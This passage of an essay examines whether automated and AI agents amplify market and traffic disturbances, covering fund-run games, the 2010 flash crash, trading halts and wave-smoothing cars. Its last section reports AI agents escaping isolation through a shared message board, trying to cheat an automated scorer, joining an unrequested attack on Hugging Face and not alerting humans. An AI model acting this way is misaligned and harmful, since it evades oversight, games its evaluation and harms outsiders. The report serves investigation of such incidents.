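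I don't expect every learning investor to have this fault, though. These Q-learners revise only their estimate for the action they took. A real investor who has left a fund can still look up what it paid, and a program that used this information would soon correct an estimate that was too low. Anand and colleagues note that constant experimentation would also help, but consider it unrealistic because training is costly.

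### Models that disagree about each other

For the language-model version, the researchers sent the same description of the game to DeepSeek R1 30 times and treated each answer as one investor's decision. Default risk barely changed these decisions, because the model calculated average payoffs instead of learning from losses. All the investors redeemed when the economy was weak enough, all stayed when it was strong enough, and in between some redeemed and some stayed.

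In their written reasoning, the investors generally worked out correctly that, at a θ of 0.55, staying pays only if no more than 13 others leave. They differed in what they expected of one another. Some stayed because they thought everyone would see the benefit of staying. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, or because they were preparing for the worst. Those who gave each of the others an even chance of leaving also redeemed, which was correct on that assumption, since the expected 14 or 15 departures would exceed the limit.

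This disagreement makes the outcome harder to predict, but a partial run does less harm than a full one. At a θ of 0.6, each redemption reduces the investors' combined payoff by 50 cents. If half of the 30 investors leave, the group loses $7.50, compared with $15 in a full run. The Q-learners without default risk would have lost nothing at the same θ.

More of the model's answers favoured staying when the researchers removed the story about a fund from the prompt and described only actions A and B. They suspect that talk of money makes the model more cautious. The experiment used a single model, and each investor made one decision without seeing any results. It therefore can't show whether language models would come to agree after a few rounds, or would learn to avoid a choice after it turned out badly.

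### Better information and more sudden runs

In another version, each investor received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of its exact value. The language-model investors then stopped disagreeing about how the others would decide. They all reasoned that each of the others would redeem if its own estimate fell below some threshold, as game theory predicts. With the numbers above, that threshold is about 0.57. But the Q-learners redeemed more than theory predicts when the estimates were rough.

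The formula for this version gives the average share of the 30 investors who redeem:

| Strength of the economy (θ) | Estimates within 0.05 of the truth | Estimates within 0.01 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 22% | 0% |
| 0.58 | 42% | 9% |
| 0.56 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.54 | 82% | 100% |

As the economy weakens, investors with rough estimates leave gradually. Those with precise estimates nearly all stay until they nearly all go.

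In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) use the same kind of model to argue that AI will make the move from calm to crisis more abrupt. One reason is that AI agents have more precise information, and another is that they may rely on the same sources. The single threshold of 0.57 exists only because each investor has a separate estimate. If they all used the same estimate, a run would again be possible anywhere up to 0.76. The third reason is speed, because an agent that expects others to leave within seconds has to leave before them.

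Naked Capitalism's *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (2024) applies this to AI in the departments that manage banks' cash. When such an AI detects rising uncertainty, it can lend to others at a profit, which steadies the market, or hold on to the bank's money, which might set off a wider crisis. It decides quickly either way, so stress that used to build over days or weeks could build in minutes or hours, leaving a central bank much less time to step in.

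The table partly supports the objection that better information prevents needless runs. At a θ of 0.60, more than a fifth of the investors with rough estimates leave a fund that would have paid them more for staying, while none of those with precise estimates do. But at 0.56, the run is partial with rough estimates and complete with precise ones. Averaged over all values of θ, the number of redemptions is the same in both columns.

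More precise estimates don't help prevent runs between 0.50 and 0.57. Investors in that range leave because they fear others will, and they would be right to leave even if they knew the state of the fund perfectly. To prevent these runs, they would need reliable information about each other. AI agents might provide it, for example by letting others inspect the rule they will follow, but neither the model nor the experiment includes this.

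The theory therefore gives good reasons to expect more sudden runs, but weaker reasons to expect more of them.

### What automated traders did on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, trading programs faced prices far outside their normal range. Two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to Financial Planning, a trade publication that summarised the report, trading systems paused, and people who had already sent sell orders found no buyers.

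Some of those orders went through at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post when they don't really want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Pausing is a sensible precaution for a firm whose program may be acting on faulty data. But when many firms paused together, the market lost the buyers who would normally have kept prices reasonable.

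*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines how the fastest traders in the futures market behaved while a single investor was trying to sell 75,000 contracts. These were the 16 most active accounts among the traders who buy and sell all day without holding much. They bought at first as prices fell, but never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the exchange paused trading, they rapidly sold about 2,000 of them while the price dropped further.

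Their trades followed price changes much as they had on the previous three days, so there is no sign that they recognised the crash and fled from it. They held very little, as usual, so they could not absorb such a large sale. Slower traders of the same type did change their behaviour. They kept what they had bought until after the pause, but they never held more than 1,500 contracts. By then, the remaining offers to buy in that market were less than 1% of what they had been that morning.

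A program can withdraw by shutting down or by reaching the limit on what it will hold. The market makers in Aldridge's model instead withdraw when their losses exceed what they earn on each trade. A preset limit does not change with the program's experience. An adaptive agent might have worked out that the fall was temporary and bought more, but only if its owner had allowed it to hold more.

### Do trading halts calm a market?

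The fall in the futures market ended when an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, as traders sold only 1,100 contracts. During the halt, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

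This is encouraging, but it is one case. Halts begin after extreme price moves, which often partly reverse anyway. The pause covered only the futures market, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Regulators later introduced halts for single shares, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes as five-minute stops after a price moves by 10% within five minutes.

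Halts can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell through both limits within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. Many traders probably rushed to sell before the market closed. But prices were already falling that week, so we can't tell how much the rule added to the fall.

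The incentive to rush depends on how long the halt will last. Suppose a trader must raise cash today and can sell a share now for $96 or wait and get $97 on average. Without a halt, waiting is better. But suppose a further fall would close the market until tomorrow, and missing the deadline would cost $5. If the chance of a closure is above 20%, the trader should sell at once. That sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which makes waiting riskier for everyone else.

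A five-second halt does such a trader almost no harm, so the trader has little reason to sell ahead of it. It gives software plenty of time to place new orders but gives people almost none. A longer halt gives people time to think, but also gives traders a stronger reason to sell before it starts. Agents that predict halts well would sell sooner, so more capable traders could make long halts less effective. Anand and colleagues recommend safeguards such as circuit breakers that work whatever type of AI investors use, but their experiment doesn't include one.

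A fund can give investors less reason to run by charging those who leave for the cost of their redemptions. In the game, it could pay 80 cents for each redeemed share instead of $1. It would then sell exactly $1 of assets for each investor who left, and the payoff from staying would no longer depend on how many others redeemed. At a θ of 0.8, it would also take seven defaults in a row, instead of five, to make a Q-learner switch from staying to redeeming. But the fund would need to know λ, which is hardest to estimate when everyone is trying to sell.

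## What automated systems in use have done

Automated systems have traded shares, followed other cars and set shop prices for many years, so there is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Most of these systems follow fixed rules, so they are better evidence of how speed, competition and a controller's goal affect a runaway than of how learning does. The exception is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that could reason and talk to one another joined an attack that nobody had asked for.

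### Fast traders on calm days and bad ones

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) measured how trading programs affect a market. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, which made trading by program easier. It introduced the change for a few shares at a time, so the researchers could compare shares that already had the new system with shares still waiting for it. According to Aldridge's summary, automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. The benefit was clearest for large companies' shares.

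High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. A 2014 study by Brogaard and colleagues (also reviewed by Aldridge) found that these firms trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, as Friedman's successful speculator does.

Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied sudden large price moves in shares of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. When one share moved sharply on its own, high-frequency traders mostly traded against the move and absorbed the buying or selling pressure. When several shares moved sharply at once, they added more pressure than they absorbed. There was little sign that they had caused the moves.

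A limit on a firm's total risk would produce this pattern. Suppose a firm will hold at most $10 million of shares and normally buys $2 million of any share that falls too far. If ten shares fall together, it has to stop buying after five, and if its losses then reduce its limit, it has to sell. A firm that steadies individual shares can therefore unsettle the whole market when many fall at once.

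None of this evidence compares programs that learn with programs that don't. The 2003 study used a market with less automation as its baseline, so it shows that programs can improve on what came before them, but it doesn't test whether their intelligence makes a difference.

### A race that costs more than it moves prices

If a share is on offer at $10.01 when news raises its value to $10.05, the first trader to reach the exchange can buy it and make four cents a share, unless the seller cancels the out-of-date offer in time. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that such races are built into markets that handle orders one by one. The prices of two assets that follow the same index move together over a minute but not over a thousandth of a second, so one of them is regularly out of date for an instant.

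Each trading firm has to buy faster equipment because its rivals might, but if they all do, none gains an advantage. For one pair of assets, traded in Chicago and New York, the typical opportunity to profit from a gap between their prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each opportunity hardly changed, so firms had as much reason as before to keep spending on speed.

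Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using London Stock Exchange messages that included failed orders and so showed who lost. In the largest British shares, they found about one race a minute per share. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only half the smallest possible price change, but they estimated the total across the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

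These figures are evidence of waste more than instability. Firms in a race all want to make the same trade, so the price ends up in the same place whoever wins. The firms' spending escalated while the mispricings they raced for became briefer. An arms race can apparently run for years without making disturbances larger, at least on the days these studies cover.

It could still do harm indirectly. Traders who post offers lose money when someone accepts an out-of-date offer before they can change it, so they charge more for trading and may offer less. If they do offer less, a forced sale moves the price further.

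Batch auctions would remove the advantage of arriving a microsecond early, because all the orders in a batch trade together. But they also delay the effect of news on prices. In 2020 Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. According to a study that Aldridge cites, small and mid-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. By 2014 Taiwan had shortened the interval between auctions to five seconds, which is still far longer than is needed to stop a race that lasts microseconds. The drawbacks of a much shorter interval might be small.

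Field evidence on language-model traders is limited. In late 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies, and four of them lost money. Accounts of that size don't noticeably move prices, so the contest couldn't show whether such traders calm or unsettle a market.

### One car on a ring road

Traffic allows a cleaner test, because researchers can switch a controller on and off. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to close any gap that opened in front of them. After 79 seconds a stop-and-go wave had formed without any obstacle or lane change to start it.

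One of the cars could control its own speed. It held a set speed and slowed down only when it came too close to the car ahead. The researchers tried several speeds in turn:

| Controlled car | Spread of all cars' speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Hard braking per car per km |
|---|---|---|
| Driven normally, wave present | 3.31 | 8.58 |
| Set to 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 |
| Set to 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 |
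| Set to 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Set to 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| Set to 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Driven normally again | 1.44 | 2.95 |

With the controlled car set to 7.5 metres a second, the spread of speeds was 81% lower than during the first wave. The cars used 42.5% less fuel, and 14% more of them passed any given point per hour. When set to 8.0 metres a second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up and braking, and the wave returned. The wave also returned when the human driver took over.

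The controlled car works as a buffer. If the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 10 metres a second and ten seconds at 5, a controlled car that holds 7.5 covers the same distance, while the gap between them grows by 25 metres and then shrinks by 25 metres. The driver behind the controlled car has no reason to brake. The gap provides the kind of spare capacity that matters in the structural view, which the drivers who had to close every gap lacked.

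One car in 21 could do this, whereas one fundamentalist among a thousand forecasters changes almost nothing, because the agents are connected differently. The price depends on the average forecast, which dilutes the effect of each one. In a single lane, a change of speed passes through every car in turn, so the cars' growth factors multiply, as they did for the two booksellers. If 20 drivers each enlarge a speed change by 5%, it grows by a factor of 2.65 per lap. Adding one car that passes on only a third of what it receives lowers the factor to 0.88, so the change shrinks with each lap.

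This did not require an intelligent car. In a second run, a trained person followed the same rule by watching the speedometer, and the spread of speeds fell by 49.5%. In both of these runs, observers who could see the whole ring chose a suitable speed. In a third run, the car calculated its own target from its average speed over the past 38 seconds, which cut the spread by 54.7% without outside help. All three versions reduced the wave, but each was run only once, so their ranking doesn't mean much.

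### Cruise control that passed the shock on

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen distance from the car ahead, is a fixed-rule agent in the sense used here, despite its name. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A line of cars is "string stable" if a small disturbance shrinks as it passes from one car to the next. None of the seven models was string stable at either the shortest or the longest following distance.

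The researchers then lined up seven identical cars behind a leader driving at 50 miles an hour. When the leader slowed by 6 miles an hour, each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last one slowed by 25 miles an hour. Its cruise control then switched off, and the driver had to take over. The slowdown grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car, close to the booksellers' 1.27 per round.

Gunter and colleagues describe the controllers with a simple equation:

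acceleration = a × (gap − gap at rest − T × own speed) + c × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here T is the time gap the driver has chosen, and a and c set how strongly the car reacts to being at the wrong distance and to a difference in speed. If sensors worked instantly, disturbances of every length would shrink along the line only if

aT² + 2cT ≥ 2

With the values the researchers fitted to the seven models, the left side lies between about 0.3 and 0.9. Sensor delays make the requirement stricter. At the shortest setting, the model in the eight-car test has a T of 0.82 seconds and a c of 0.34. For the left side to reach 2, c would have to be about 1.2, so the car would have to respond three and a half times as strongly to any change in the speed of the car ahead.

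Manufacturers presumably design these systems for the safety and comfort of the people in the car. A gentle response is pleasant for them, but the design goal doesn't include its effect on cars further back. The ring-road car had no better information about other drivers' intentions. The difference was that its designers had built it to smooth traffic.

Human drivers also produce traffic waves, so cruise control does not necessarily make traffic worse. Gunter and colleagues caution that the commercial systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do, but they left that comparison for later work.

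In November 2022 the CIRCLES project tried wave-smoothing with 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It used the cars' existing cruise control and added estimates of the traffic further ahead, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). So cruise control that normally just follows the vehicle in front could be aimed at smoothing traffic instead, with much the same equipment.

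Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car driving differently in one of a motorway's four lanes reduced swings in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. This is encouraging because traffic is harder to smooth on a motorway than on a ring, as other drivers can change lanes to get around the controlled car or fill the gap it needs.

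CIRCLES aimed to make traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, but its evidence on fuel is less direct because it depends heavily on models that calculate fuel use from a car's movements. In the ring experiment, every car had a logger that measured its fuel use.

Some of the 100 cars used controllers that the researchers had trained by trial and error in simulation. Learning can therefore help find a rule that calms traffic. But these controllers didn't keep learning on the road, and they didn't compete with anyone, so they faced none of the pressures that make a trading agent join a bubble.

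### Shops and petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as changing them more often and reacting faster to rivals. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The rise followed roughly a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

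But the researchers couldn't inspect the programs, and prices can rise without any learning. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five online retailers. Some could change prices every hour, others only daily or weekly, and the faster ones tended to be cheaper. In Brown and MacKay's model, this difference in speed can keep prices up even if the fast shop only follows a fixed formula. Suppose a slow shop charges $10 and knows that a fast rival will always charge 5% less. If the slow shop cut its price to $9, the rival would go to $8.55 within the hour. The slow shop would gain few customers and lose a dollar on each sale, so it stays at $10.

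We can't attribute the rise in German margins to learning because we lack a comparison with similar stations that used equally fast software with fixed rules. If margins rose as much at such stations, speed would be the more likely cause.

These studies suggest that competing programs can keep prices steady at a higher level, but they provide little evidence about price spirals. Many petrol buyers drive past an expensive station, and an owner would soon notice a price of $50 a litre, so a spiral like the fly book's would probably be short whichever software the station used.

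### Hundreds of agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 used this message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so they could pass the tests by cheating.

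Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, a research non-profit. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Only about 20% were involved until one agent showed that an early step worked, after which participation climbed within hours.

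Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One reasoned: "peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe three clearer cases of restraint:

- One agent judged the activity malicious and took no part.
- Another continued but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines.
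- A third asked the board before emailing a researcher to request access to data. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first one seems to have obeyed.

Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and some raised the matter on the board instead.

The agents could stop one another. After one agent tried a risky experiment and never reported back, others warned everyone not to repeat it, and the group became more careful. The agents also had agreed-upon terms for pausing or vetoing an action. But they used these mainly to protect shared work, and the veto described above stopped one email but not the attack.

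The agents often gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest, so selfishness was not the problem. They cooperated well and the harm fell on outsiders, unlike in the bubbles and runs of earlier sections, where agents harm their own group by pursuing their private interests.

They probably didn't end the attack themselves either. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, most likely because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Interest had also begun to fade, because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

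It is less clear how far the agents followed each other. Of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and an AI model classified them with little human checking. Many agents might therefore have joined without any example to follow once they knew the attack was possible, although they knew that only because others had told them.

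The investigation covers only agents that took part in the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so the share that joined leaves out any agent that found the board and left it alone. About 500 agents used the board without attacking, but not all of them refused to attack, since many had probably finished before the attack began.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read over a thousand very long transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved. The investigators didn't notice it lying but weren't confident that they would have. The three cases of restraint are therefore examples, and there may have been more.

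These agents clearly amplified the disturbance compared with fixed-rule programs, which would have failed their impossible problem and stopped. But that comparison is too easy to explain much about why so many agents joined. Researchers could study this in a sealed simulation by telling two groups of agents that the attack was possible and showing only one group hundreds of others taking part. If both groups joined equally often, the example of others would matter little. Researchers could also add a few agents instructed to object publicly and count how many of the rest then held back.
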